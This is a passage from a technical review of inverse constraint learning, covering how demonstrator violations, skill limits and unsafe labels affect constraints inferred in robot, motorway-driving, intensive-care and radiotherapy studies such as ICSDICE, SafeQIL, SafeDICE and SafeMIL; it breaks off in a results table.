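### Why random actions are a poor model of rule-breaking

Using random actions to produce more violations also tends to make the demonstrators less skilled, because a random action can carry a robot over the limit but can also make it stumble, turn around or waste energy. When the learned policy gets worse, the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the violations and how much from the lower skill.

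In another of the benchmark's experiments, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements through the environment, and the algorithms generally still worked until the noise became large. A moderate amount even helped MECL and BC2L, because it led them to infer stricter constraints. Liu and colleagues usually discard runs that violate the constraints, so noise without violations may do less harm than noise with them. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because noise in the environment also affects the learner, whereas random actions affected only the demonstrators.

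Random actions also don't reproduce habitual violations such as speeding. A Half-Cheetah that did the equivalent would run smoothly past −3 and keep going, earning more reward than any run in that direction that stayed within the limit. A robot that acts at random crosses the limit less consistently and gains less from it. An algorithm could learn to discount these random crossings and still accept a violation that many skilled demonstrators repeat.

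The percentage of violating trajectories also doesn't measure how much of each trajectory is in violation. A Half-Cheetah run lasts 1,000 steps and counts as violating whether one step or 800 are beyond the limit. For a neural method that averages over steps, a run with 800 violating steps could have hundreds of times as much influence as a run with one, so two datasets with 50% violating trajectories could have very different effects.

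Random actions resemble slips, so they are not a good model of a consistent lack of skill either. None of the demonstrators in this test lacked an ability, unlike the person who cannot climb the ladder.

### Motorway traffic with simulated demonstrators

The benchmark also includes a driving task based on HighD, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each one, a program drives one car while the surrounding traffic follows the recording.

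Since the real drivers' constraints are unknown, the demonstrations again come from trained programs. Liu and colleagues gave these programs two constraints: a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars.

More realistic rules caused problems in the simulation. The usual advice to leave a two-second gap meant keeping about 60 metres away at the average speed in the recordings, and programs trained with that rule often drove off the road to keep their distance. A limit of 35 metres per second failed because the car was already going faster at the start of many scenarios. The final constraints are therefore ones the simulated drivers could obey, and the task does not show what rules human drivers follow.

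With clean demonstrations, the four algorithms produced policies that broke the speed limit in 14% to 33% of runs and the distance limit in 19% to 41%. GACL broke both limits least often, but it also earned by far the lowest reward, and its car left the road much more often than the others. A low violation rate can mean that the algorithm learned the rule, or that the car did not drive far enough to break it. Liu and colleagues did not test violating demonstrators on the motorway.

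### Learning from a fixed dataset

All four algorithms learn by trial and error in a simulator. Offline methods learn only from recordings, which is safer than trial and error in a real car. But Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that this makes the composition of the data more important.

If every expert in the two-route example takes the long route, with a cost of 12, an online learner can still try the short one and discover that its cost is only 10. An offline learner can discover this only if someone in its dataset took the short route. Researchers therefore often add a second dataset from less careful demonstrators. Violations in this dataset are useful because they show what breaking the rule would gain, whereas a merely poor trip, with a cost of 20, gives no reason to suspect a rule. Violations in the expert dataset, however, loosen the inferred constraint just as they do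 in online learning.

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, an offline method that looks for "superior distributions", patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the experts did. Methods of this family weight each recorded step so that the weighted data look like the behaviour of a single possible policy. The weighting can join the start of one recording to the end of another, so no demonstrator needs to have taken the whole better route. ICSDICE extracts the constraint from the superior distributions and favours constraints that forbid little.

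This applies to a fixed dataset Chou and colleagues' argument that a path better than the expert's must break a constraint, and it also relies on good experts. Suppose the experts are mediocre and the second dataset includes one excellent, lawful driver. That driver would earn a higher reward than the experts, so the algorithm could count the behaviour as superior and might forbid it, which would make the inferred constraint less accurate than it was without that driver's data.

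Quan and colleagues used datasets for five robot tasks, each with about 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from weaker policies. Figures from Zhang and colleagues, who reused these datasets, imply that between 23% and 74% of the weaker policies' steps break the true constraint, depending on the task. But the robots and constraints also differ between tasks, so comparing the five results does not isolate the effect of the datasets' composition. Isolating it would require changing the shares of violating and poor trajectories for the same robot.

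### A comparison using only safe demonstrations

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared ICSDICE with their own method, which infers constraints from expert demonstrations alone. Their method uses a learned model of how the robot moves to simulate small departures from the demonstrations and find alternatives with higher reward.

The first experiments used four mazes. The demonstrators were programs that planned the shortest permitted route and then followed it closely. The researchers measured how well the inferred unsafe region matched the true one by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The researchers' method averaged 0.707, and ICSDICE averaged 0.425 even though it had 7,000 additional steps of weaker data. The difference was largest for a disk-shaped obstacle, where the researchers' method scored 0.815 and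 ICSDICE scored 0.428.

For this measurement, the researchers marked each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe. The result shows how well each method located the obstacle, but not whether it would have forbidden too much or too little with its own threshold.

They then tested the five robots, whose constraints limited speeds, joint movements or positions. Policies that used the constraints their method inferred spent 34.6% to 96.8% fewer steps in violation than policies that used ICSDICE's. An Ant robot with a speed limit averaged 2.8 steps in violation per 1,000, compared with 87.5 under ICSDICE's constraints. The Half-Cheetah averaged 54, compared with 83. Reward was higher on two robots and lower on the other three.

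Part of this improvement probably came from forbidding too much. On all five robots, the learned constraint accepted fewer of the weaker policies' steps than the true constraint did:

| Robot and limit | Accepted by the true constraint | Accepted by the learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 51% | 36% |
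| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 20% |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two halves of their method separately and found the opposite errors that the theory predicts. When they trained the constraint only on higher-reward alternatives, it rejected every step in the weaker dataset for every robot. Under this constraint, the Half-Cheetah never broke its limit, but it earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. When they used only the demonstrations and the conditions for optimality, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five robots. For the Ant with a speed limit, it accepted 99% of the steps, when the true figure was 77%.

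### A limit that the demonstrator never reached

When Zhang and colleagues gave their method the form of the constraint and one demonstration, it recovered the Half-Cheetah's limit of −3 almost exactly. For an Ant with the same limit, the method estimated −2.05, so the inferred rule wrongly forbade almost a third of the track between the origin and the true limit.

Zhang and colleagues link this error to the demonstration, which fitted the optimality conditions poorly. Because every demonstrated step must obey the inferred limit, the Ant cannot have gone further back than about −2.05. It may have stopped early or found enough reward in the other direction. In either case, it never reached the real boundary, and the method placed the limit short of it. ICSDICE's estimate was too loose for the Ant, at −3.99, and too strict for the Half-Cheetah, at −1.23.

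This Ant is the closest the work comes to testing a flawed demonstrator, but the test was accidental and involved a single recording. Experiments in the appendices vary the length of the simulated departures, the rule for selecting them and the parts of the training objective, but no experiment deliberately makes the experts worse.

In one appendix, the researchers examined a related problem by replacing the known reward with a neural network's approximation of it. The method therefore assumed a slightly different goal from the one the experts pursued, as it would with an overcautious driver. When the network was trained only to predict the reward's value, violations rose on all five robots, to between 1.9 and 5.8 times their previous level. Training it to match the reward's slope as well reduced violations, because the optimality conditions depend on how reward changes with small movements.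 A method that relies heavily on the demonstrator's optimality can therefore be sensitive to a fairly small error about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Trading reward for caution

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns a cautious policy without inferring an explicit constraint. It estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected to follow it. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, SafeQIL replaces the task's reward with a penalty and discourages values above that of a matched demonstrated state. The policy can still enter unfamiliar states, but it gains little by staying there.

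The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks. For each task, a person controlled the robot with a keyboard to provide 40 demonstrations, all with zero safety cost. The table gives average reward followed by average safety cost. The unconstrained learner is a standard algorithm that is trained only to maximize reward.

| Task | Human | Unconstrained learner | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
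| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 93% compared with the unconstrained learner, but it lost at least half the reward on every task, and its reward was negative on the two car tasks. VICRL was safer on the boundary task at almost the same reward, but on the goal task its safety cost was higher than the unconstrained learner's.

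On three of the four tasks, the person earned more reward than SafeQIL without incurring any cost, so safety did not require giving up that much reward. SafeQIL's low rewards therefore also reflect what the algorithm could learn from the demonstrations.

The goal task also shows how hard it is to interpret a demonstrator's lower reward. The person earned 11.4 and the unconstrained learner earned 27.5. Some of the difference must come from avoiding hazards, and some may come from steering with a keyboard. An algorithm that attributes all of it to the constraint will infer one that forbids too much.

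Pushing the box has the reverse problem, because the person was much better at it than the unconstrained learner. If the learner cannot push a box well enough to find a higher-reward path that the person avoided, it may miss the constraint. This may help explain why Anwar and colleagues' method still had a cost of at least 179 on this task in both versions tested.

The researchers then increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to 80, 160 and 320. They expected this to help, but report that most of the algorithms generally got worse. They attribute this to the person's strategy drifting over several days of recording, so that the larger datasets contained conflicting ways of handling the same situation. The person also seems to have improved, since the average reward in the box-pushing demonstrations rose by 20% between the smallest and largest datasets.

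The evidence for a decline is mixed. On the goal task, SafeQIL's cost was about 34 with both 40 and 160 demonstrations, but its reward was twice as high with 160. On the box task, its cost rose from 57 to 100 with 160 demonstrations and then fell to 77 with 320. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the researchers did not test drift separately from the amount of data. None of the demonstrations broke a rule, so violations cannot explain the changes.

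### Separating skill from obedience

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, come closest to treating skill and obedience as separate properties. They give the learner one set of demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, and another that earn high rewards but may break the rules. A third, unlabelled set supplies more information about how the environment works. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the learner spends taking action a in state s, and let d_S and d_P be the same quantity for the safe and high-performing demonstrators. The learner then solves

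minimise the divergence of d from d_P, subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

The safe demonstrators determine which actions are available, and the high-performing ones determine how often to use them. If careful drivers occasionally take a fast lane, the learner can take it all the time. Earlier methods would have kept the learner's overall behaviour close to that of the careful drivers, making it slow too. Seo and colleagues report that their method remained robust when they reduced the quantity or quality of the data. They also tested it on a real mobile robot that people had driven by remote control.

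But DexDICE learns a policy rather than a constraint, and someone has to sort the demonstrations first. It also excludes behavior that the safe demonstrators can't perform. If none of them can climb the ladder, DexDICE excludes climbing it, even if every high-performing demonstrator does so without violating a constraint.

No published experiment appears to have varied demonstrators' skill and their violations independently and then measured the inferred constraint. Such an experiment would be fairly quick on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where one training run on a simulated robot takes two to four hours. Researchers could vary skill alone by stopping the demonstrators' training early and keeping only the runs that obey the limit. They could vary violations alone by training equally capable demonstrators with a limit of −4 instead of −3 and mixing different shares of their runs into the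 data. They would then need to measure both how much permitted track the inferred constraint forbids and how much forbidden track it permits, because a policy's violation rate does not separate these errors.

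## Evidence from human demonstrations and records

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the demonstrator's mistakes and violations. Real people's mistakes and violations follow patterns that nobody designed, so a method that tolerates simulated ones may fail on real ones. In a few studies, researchers built the setting in which they recorded people performing a task, so they knew the true constraint. In studies that use hospital records, nobody can state exactly which constraint the clinicians obeyed.

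### Walking with and without an obstacle

In their walking experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a distance-based reward from people crossing the floor without the obstacle. They report having 16 volunteers but don't give the number of walks.

Learning the reward in the empty room also measures how directly these people walk. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their formulas because the size of the reward can do the same job, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the two-route example, if people take the short route on a share s of trips when no rule exists, then

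β = ½ ln(s/(1 − s))

A share of 88% gives β = 1, and a share of 55% gives β = 0.1. These two values led to opposite conclusions from the same five trips. Estimating β from a recording made without the constraint can avoid the need to guess a value that decides the result.

Such a recording would also reveal a demonstrator who cannot climb the ladder, because they would take the long route even when nothing forbade the short one. But the reward must be able to represent that choice, and a reward that penalises only distance cannot, because it always makes the shorter path at least as attractive. Some habits also appear only when there is something to avoid. If people keep a metre away from obstacles, a recording made in an empty room won't show it.

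The researchers considered only floor squares as possible constraints and assumed that people could move freely in every direction. They stopped adding constraints at a threshold of 0.1, which they had chosen because it produced few spurious constraints on the simulated grid. They could judge this only because they knew the grid's true constraints. On the human data, the same threshold gave the mixed result described earlier, leaving part of the obstacle unmarked and marking three free squares.

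The missed squares matter because a robot entering from another side of the room could plan a path through an unmarked part of the obstacle. The experiment also doesn't test violations, since the method cannot mark any square that a volunteer stepped on.

### Steering in a driving simulator

Chou and colleagues recorded people's steering commands in a driving simulator. The drivers had to go around an orange box and then between some trees. The simulated car moved at a constant speed and had a limit on how sharply it could turn. Shorter drive times counted as better.

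To allow for imperfect driving, the researchers used their probabilistic variant. If a drive had cost c, the probability that a lower-cost path was unsafe fell from 1 at a cost of 0.9c to 0 at c. For a 20-second drive, they treated a 17-second alternative as certainly unsafe and gave a 19-second one a 50% probability of being unsafe. The cut-off at 0.9c corresponds to a suboptimality bound δ of about 11%.

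This test had the highest error in the paper. Chou and colleagues expected this because some trajectories would have the wrong probability. The error came close to zero in another test with the same type of car, but that test had a different obstacle and used the yes-or-no version of the program, which cannot use probabilities. Comparing the two tests therefore does not show how much of the error came from the human drivers. The error measure also counts both free cells marked as unsafe and unsafe cells marked as free, so it is unclear whether the drivers' imperfections led to spurious constraints, missed ones or both.

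For this test, Chou and colleagues guarantee that the cells the program marks as certainly unsafe lie within the true obstacle plus a margin. But the margin is as wide as the distance the car could cover in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest trajectory. They note that such bounds are very conservative in practice.

The researchers could have estimated the drivers' skill better. When the experimenter places the obstacle, a planner can calculate the fastest permitted drive, and comparing each person's time with it gives that person's shortfall. Nobody can do this on a real road with unknown rules, but simulator measurements could at least show whether 11% is a reasonable allowance and whether shortfalls are spread evenly up to that limit.

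### When the controls set the limit

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* tests whether a robot can learn to outperform a competent person who is limited by their equipment, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm in only one plane at a time.

In the simplest test of the new method, the demonstrator is a program that crosses a grid by moving only up, down, left or right. Its single demonstration takes 32 moves, the fewest possible under that restriction. The learner may also move diagonally, so its shortest possible path takes 24 moves. The new method averaged 25.2 moves, and every method it was compared with needed more than 32. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the demonstrations averaged 264 steps, the new method 103 and the best alternative 113.

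Programs generated the demonstrations for those tests, but people recorded 550 demonstrations in simulation for a robot arm that had to pick up a cube. They used a game controller on which each button moved the arm along one axis or worked the gripper, so the arm had to go across, stop and then go down. On a real arm, a policy trained to copy the demonstrators took 100 seconds to pick up the cube, while one trained with the new method took 12.

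The copying method, called behavioural cloning, learns which action the demonstrator took in each situation. Since the controller could move the arm along only one axis at a time, the robot learned to move that way too, although its motors could have moved it along several axes at once. More demonstrations with the same controller wouldn't have helped, because none of them could include a diagonal movement.

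The new method ignores the demonstrators' actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal. A demonstrated state's score falls by a fixed percentage, 5% in the arm experiment, for each step that remained. The robot earns a reward for moving to a state with a higher score. The method also scores states that no demonstrator visited. If one of the robot's own attempts passes through two states that the method can score with confidence, the states between them get intermediate scores. A shortcut between two familiar states can therefore earn a reward even though nobody demonstrated it.

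Constraint inference would make a worse mistake than copying the demonstration. On the grid, the diagonal path is shorter than the demonstration and nobody took it, so the algorithm would infer that it breaks a rule. Allowing for suboptimality would prevent this only if δ were at least 0.33. For the arm, δ would have to exceed 7 if the demonstrations took about as long as the robot that copied them, and with a δ that large the algorithm would learn almost nothing about real rules.

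A simpler solution is possible when the researcher knows what the controls allow. The sampling method of Chou and colleagues already takes the system's control limits as an input, so a researcher could enter the joystick's limits instead of the robot's. The algorithm would then compare the demonstration only with paths that the demonstrator could have taken. On the grid, no such path is shorter than 32 moves, so the diagonal would no longer look forbidden. This works for a joystick because its limits are documented, but there is no such documentation of what a particular driver can do.

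The goal-based method has the opposite weakness to constraint inference. It treats unused shortcuts as opportunities, which was correct in these tests because no rule forbade them. If the demonstrators had avoided the diagonal because of a rule missing from the simulator, the robot would have learned to break that rule.

### Treatment records from intensive care

Researchers cannot experiment on patients to find the limits of safe treatment, but they can study hospital records, which contain thousands of decisions by trained people. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) inferred constraints from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They tested their method mainly on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but also on ventilator settings.

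For sepsis, the study divided each patient's first 72 hours into four-hour windows and described the patient's condition in each window with 48 indicators. The actions were the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward depended on a standard score for organ failure. The training data covered 14,313 patients.

The algorithm could not try out treatments, so the researchers used a model to generate counterfactual trajectories. They trained the model on the records to predict both the clinicians' next treatment and the patient's response, then gave it a high target reward and let it generate treatments. They labeled the resulting trajectories as violations and trained a cost function to be high on them and low on the recorded ones. The cost function takes the patient's history into account because clinicians may treat two patients in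 the same condition differently depending on what happened before.

This again infers a constraint from a better option that the demonstrators didn't take, which is riskier with clinicians' decisions than with paths on a grid. When the model predicts a better outcome than the clinicians achieved, the treatment behind that prediction may be a dangerous one that they rightly avoided. It may also be a better treatment than theirs, or the prediction may be wrong.

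Fang and colleagues assume that the clinicians obeyed every constraint and earned the highest possible reward, but they acknowledge as a limitation that this is unrealistic. For example, they classify vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute as unsafe, but 2.27% of the clinicians' doses were above that level. The training treats these doses as acceptable. Some may have been errors, while others may have been a reasonable last resort for a patient whose blood pressure would not rise. The researchers note that the dangerous dose differs between patients.

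They describe no step that removes patients who died, so the treatment of these patients apparently counts as expert behaviour too. In the ventilator task, a death lowers the reward, but the treatment before it still serves as an example of what is allowed. Removing the patients who died would not fix this, because some patients die despite excellent care and others survive poor care. It would also remove many of the sickest patients. If no other patients had needed very high doses, the algorithm might then infer that such doses are forbidden for everyone.

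### Judging a constraint without the answer

Fang and colleagues had no true constraint to compare against, so they relied on indirect checks. They found that patients with a higher learned cost died more often, and that the cost rose when measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure left their normal ranges. They concluded that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But the cost depends on the patient's condition as well as the treatment, so it may largely measure how ill the patient was, and very ill patients die more often even when their doctors make no mistakes.

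Another check compares a learned policy with what happened to real patients. The researchers took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, and calculated how far the policy's dose was from the one each patient had received. They then selected the half with the smallest differences and counted the survivors. If agreement with the policy had nothing to do with survival, the share would be about 50%. This table gives the shares for fluids and vasopressors combined, using four learning algorithms and four sources for the constraint:

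| Learning algorithm | No constraint | Written by hand | Written by GPT-4 | Inferred from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 56.2% |
| COptiDICE | 51.3% | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| CDT | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

All four algorithms achieved a higher share with the inferred constraint than with no constraint. With CDT, the best of them, the gain was only 1.1 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Fang and colleagues highlight a gain of 8.85 points, but that figure comes from comparing CDT under the inferred constraint with an older algorithm that had no constraint. Switching to CDT accounts for 7.75 of those points.

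This measure also favours low doses. Clinicians give little or no vasopressor to patients with milder illness, who are more likely to survive, so a policy that withholds the drug from everyone will agree with the treatment of many survivors. Under the study's hand-written constraint, CDT learned never to give more than a negligible dose, yet its share of survivors, judged on vasopressors alone, was still about 60%.

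Fang and colleagues reject that policy as too conservative and prefer the one trained under the inferred constraint, which also never gave an unsafe dose. But its highest dose was 0.11, barely inside the range they give as typical (0.1 to 0.2), so it would probably undertreat patients in severe shock. Either the inferred constraint forbids too much, or the policy stays much further from the limit than it needs to.

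Statistical estimates of how patients would fare under a policy don't resolve the question. Fang and colleagues compared ten sepsis treatment policies, including their own and some deliberately naive ones. Their own policy ranked first under weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's, but last under a doubly robust estimator, which combines such weights with a model of outcomes. The doubly robust estimator also put giving every patient the maximum dose in second place, so its rankings aren't reliable either.

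### Cancer treatment and unwritten rules

In radiotherapy, an oncologist accepts or rejects each plan before treatment begins, so the records include explicit judgements. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) used such judgements to infer constraints on plans for breast cancer. The constraints are inferred so that every accepted plan satisfies all of them and every rejected plan breaks at least one.

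These conditions resemble Chou and colleagues' integer program, but here an expert decides which plans are unacceptable, whereas their program infers this by assuming the demonstrator was optimal. An accepted plan can therefore be suboptimal without creating a spurious constraint. The inference doesn't use whether the patient later died, but it is still affected by an oncologist's mistakes, because wrongly accepting a plan loosens the constraint and wrongly rejecting one tightens it.

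The hospital's written guidelines set limits on eight measures of radiation dose. Depending on the measure, 30% to 100% of the accepted plans stayed within the limit, and no accepted plan met all eight limits. If a researcher used the guidelines as the true constraint, every accepted plan would count as a violation, and an algorithm that correctly learned what oncologists accept would appear to have failed.

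Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi instead inferred constraints from 60% of the plans and tested whether those constraints predicted oncologists' decisions on the rest. Oncologists had accepted about 98% of the test plans that satisfied the constraints, and about 94% of the accepted test plans satisfied them.

These figures are weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on new patients, because only five of the 105 plans were real. The researchers created the other 100 by randomly changing the doses in the real plans by 20%, and gave each copy the label of its original. With a random split, most of the test plans were variations on plans used in training. No oncologist had judged the copies, some of which may have been bad enough to reject. The changes probably also pushed many copies outside the guidelines, since some limits are within 10% of the prescribed dose.

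*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (May 2026) also proposes cancer care as a use for its method. Patients share limits on toxicity, but some want to live as long as possible and others prefer a milder treatment. An algorithm that assumes a single goal could mistake a common preference for a rule, so the method estimates each group's preferences separately.

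So far, the researchers have tested it only on small simulated grids, without any treatment records. Two types of demonstrator, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, had to avoid water. Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, and 86.9% of the squares it marked were forbidden. Treating all demonstrators as a single group gave 93.5% and 85.7%, so separating the preferences helped only slightly. In the illustrated example, neither type of demonstrator had visited the wrongly marked squares.

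Nobody could count those wrong marks in a hospital. The method also makes no allowance for clinicians' errors, since it considers a state as a possible constraint only if no demonstrator ever entered it. It could therefore never mark a harmful combination of drugs as forbidden if a doctor had prescribed it even once, though it could mark a harmless combination that no doctor had prescribed. The researchers do not discuss how they would treat the records of patients who died.

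### Real errors and known rules

Human data can show which errors people make and how often. Liu and colleagues chose the shares of violating trajectories in their benchmark without estimating how often people break rules. Records can supply realistic figures, at least for actions that are easy to count, such as high doses. They can also reveal errors that many people share, such as those caused by the limits of a game controller they all use. The radiotherapy plans show that experts may consistently follow a rule that differs from the written one. A simulation would include such a difference only if its designer had thought of it.

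In a simulation, researchers can test what caused an inferred constraint by removing the rule while keeping the demonstrator's skill the same, or by changing the skill while keeping the rule, and checking whether the algorithm's answer changes. Hospital records don't allow this test because they contain only what clinicians did under the rules, skills and equipment they had at the time. Simulations also let researchers count spurious and missed constraints separately. A policy that scores well on patient records may still have learned a constraint that is too strict, too loose or only a measure of illness.

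Controlled experiments with people can provide both real errors and a known rule, but existing ones mostly test skill, because few people are tempted to walk into an obstacle or drive into an orange box. A driving simulator with a speed limit and a reward for arriving early would give people a reason to break the rule. If some of them also had to steer with a poor controller, researchers could measure the effects of speeding and clumsy steering separately, and compare the inferred limit with the one they had set.

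## Experiments with demonstrations labelled unsafe

A crash or a driving instructor's objection can mark a demonstration as unsafe even when nobody can write down the rule. The label makes a violation evidence that the act is forbidden, rather than evidence that it is allowed.

In the earlier example of two routes, with β = 1 and a contamination rate of 2%, each trip along the short route divides the odds of a rule against it by 44. If a supervisor flags 90% of the trips that break a rule and 1% of those that don't, a flag on a short trip is 90 times more likely if the rule exists. Together, the trip and the flag roughly double the odds of the rule. If the supervisor watches a short trip and does not flag it, the odds fall by a factor of about 436.

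Labels also help to distinguish between explanations that more recordings could not separate. If 2 trips are short and 98 are long, a rule that people rarely break and a ladder that few people can climb fit the recordings equally well. The odds shift towards the rule by a factor of 8,100 if the supervisor flags both short trips as unsafe, and towards the ladder by a factor of 98 if the supervisor flags neither.

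### One label for a whole trajectory

The label "unsafe" usually applies to a whole recording, which researchers then call a non-preferred trajectory. The label shows only that something in the recording was bad. If the recording has ten steps, the forbidden ones could be any of 1,023 combinations.

The same problem arises in Chou and colleagues' program when it finds a path that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration. In both cases, we find the bad step by ruling out the others. Recordings labelled safe would rule out steps directly, but most of the methods below have only a few trajectories labelled unsafe and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. They therefore have to identify steps that are more common in the unsafe trajectories than in the unlabelled ones.

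### Subtracting unsafe behaviour

An obvious approach is to train a policy that behaves as differently as possible from the labelled trajectories. In 2023, Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, explained why this is unstable. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(d ‖ d_N) = Σ d(s, a) log[d(s, a) / d_N(s, a)]

where d is the share of time the learner spends on each action in each state, and d_N is the same quantity for the labelled trajectories. The divergence has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the learner ever does something that never happens in the labelled set, so a car could achieve a perfect score by speeding all day and once flashing its lights in an unusual place.

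Jang and colleagues subtract the unsafe behaviour instead. They assume that a share u of the unlabelled behaviour d_U is unsafe and resembles d_N, and that the rest is safe. The safe part is then

d_safe = (d_U − u d_N) / (1 − u)

and the learner imitates it in the ordinary way. To find u, they look for the action with the smallest ratio d_U/d_N. If only unsafe demonstrators ever take some action, its ratio is exactly u. For example, suppose 20% of unlabelled trips and all labelled trips take the short route. The ratio for the short route is 0.2, so u is 0.2, and after the subtraction only long trips remain.

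The estimate is still good if safe demonstrators occasionally take every action that unsafe ones do. Let ε be the smallest ratio, over all actions, of how often safe demonstrators take an action to how often unsafe ones do. The estimated safe behaviour then differs from the true behaviour by at most ε/(1 − ε). The published proof has a sign error and gives ε/(1 + ε), which is almost the same when ε is small. In practice, a trained classifier estimates the ratios, and relying on the smallest one is risky. If the classifier is wrongly 99% sure that a single step comes from the labelled set, u falls to about 1%, and nearly all the unsafe behaviour stays in the estimate.

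Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three simulated robots with safety limits and on two tasks in which a robot had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The demonstrators were programs, some trained only to maximise reward and others trained also to avoid safety violations. The study compared SafeDICE with plain copying of the unlabelled data (behavioural cloning), two methods that use the labels to weight what they copy, and DExperts, which combines a model of the unlabelled data with a model of the unsafe data. SafeDICE was the safest method on every measure except the worst 10% of runs with the cart and pole, where some starting positions make a violation unavoidable.

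SafeDICE's safe behaviour did not reduce its reward on the three robots, but the method earned little reward on the button task. Jang and colleagues consider this desirable because the safe demonstrator also earned little there. The policy thus learned the demonstrator's poor performance along with its safety.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) objected in *UNIQ* that the behaviour left after the subtraction may not be worth imitating, since unlabelled data can include random or incompetent behaviour. Their method returns to maximising the distance from the labelled trajectories, but adds a penalty to keep that distance under control. It searches for a reward function that is low on the labelled trajectories, together with a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. The resulting problem is neither convex nor concave, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. On two sets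 of safety tasks, UNIQ nevertheless outperformed SafeDICE and the other methods tested.

### SafeMIL: comparing groups of trajectories

Multiple-instance learning is a standard technique for labels that cover groups of examples. The learner receives bags of examples, and a bag counts as positive if at least one example in it is positive. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) fills each bag with K trajectories, although it would also be natural to treat each trajectory as a bag of steps.

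Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw K trajectories from the labelled set to form a "negative" bag.
2. Draw K trajectories from the unlabelled set. This bag counts as positive if it contains at least one safe trajectory.
3. Score each bag by adding up a learned cost ĉ(s, a), between 0 and 1, over the steps of each trajectory and averaging over the K trajectories.
4. Adjust ĉ so that the labelled bag scores higher than the unlabelled one.

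If a share p of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of K unlabelled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 10%, this is 10% for single trajectories, 57% for bags of eight and practically 100% for the bags of 128 used in the main experiments. If all unsafe trajectories have the same cost, one safe trajectory is enough to give the unlabelled bag a lower cost than the unsafe bag. If their costs vary, large bags still help because they bring both bags' scores closer to their averages.

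The loss for the last step comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log[exp(S_N) / (exp(S_N) + exp(S_U))]

S_N and S_U are the scores of the labelled and unlabelled bags. The loss depends only on the difference between them. For very large bags, that difference is

S_N − S_U = Σ [f_N(s, a) − f_U(s, a)] ĉ(s, a)

where f_N and f_U are the average number of times a trajectory in each set contains the step, with later steps counting slightly less. If the algorithm could choose ĉ separately for every step, the best choice would be 1 wherever f_N is larger and 0 wherever f_U is larger. A neural network gives smoother values, but the formula shows what the label teaches. A step becomes costly if it is more common in the labelled trajectories, whether or not it does any harm.

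Comparing the labelled and unlabelled sets partly solves the problem of finding the bad step. Walking up to the junction between the two routes is equally common in both sets, so its cost doesn't rise. But turning towards the short route is more common in the labelled set, so it becomes costly even if the rule forbids only a patch further along. The algorithm could avoid penalising the turn only if enough unlabelled walkers made it and then stayed off the patch.

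Burnwal and colleagues save computation by filling the bags with stretches of five or ten steps instead of whole trajectories. Many stretches from an unsafe trajectory are harmless, but the labelled bag should still have the higher average.

The policy then copies the unlabelled trajectories, each weighted by exp(−C/0.5), where C is its total learned cost. A trajectory whose learned cost is 2 higher than another's therefore gets about 1/55 of the weight. The learner needs no reward, because the researchers assume that all the trajectories earn high reward.

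The SafeMIL experiments used 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled trajectories on six simulated tasks. Three robots had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit, and a simple "Point" robot had to circle near a boundary, reach goals or press buttons. The table shows cost relative to a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and costs. A cost of zero means the learned policy was as safe as the reference, and a reward of 1 means it was as successful.

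| Task | Plain copying | T-REX | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | SafeMIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
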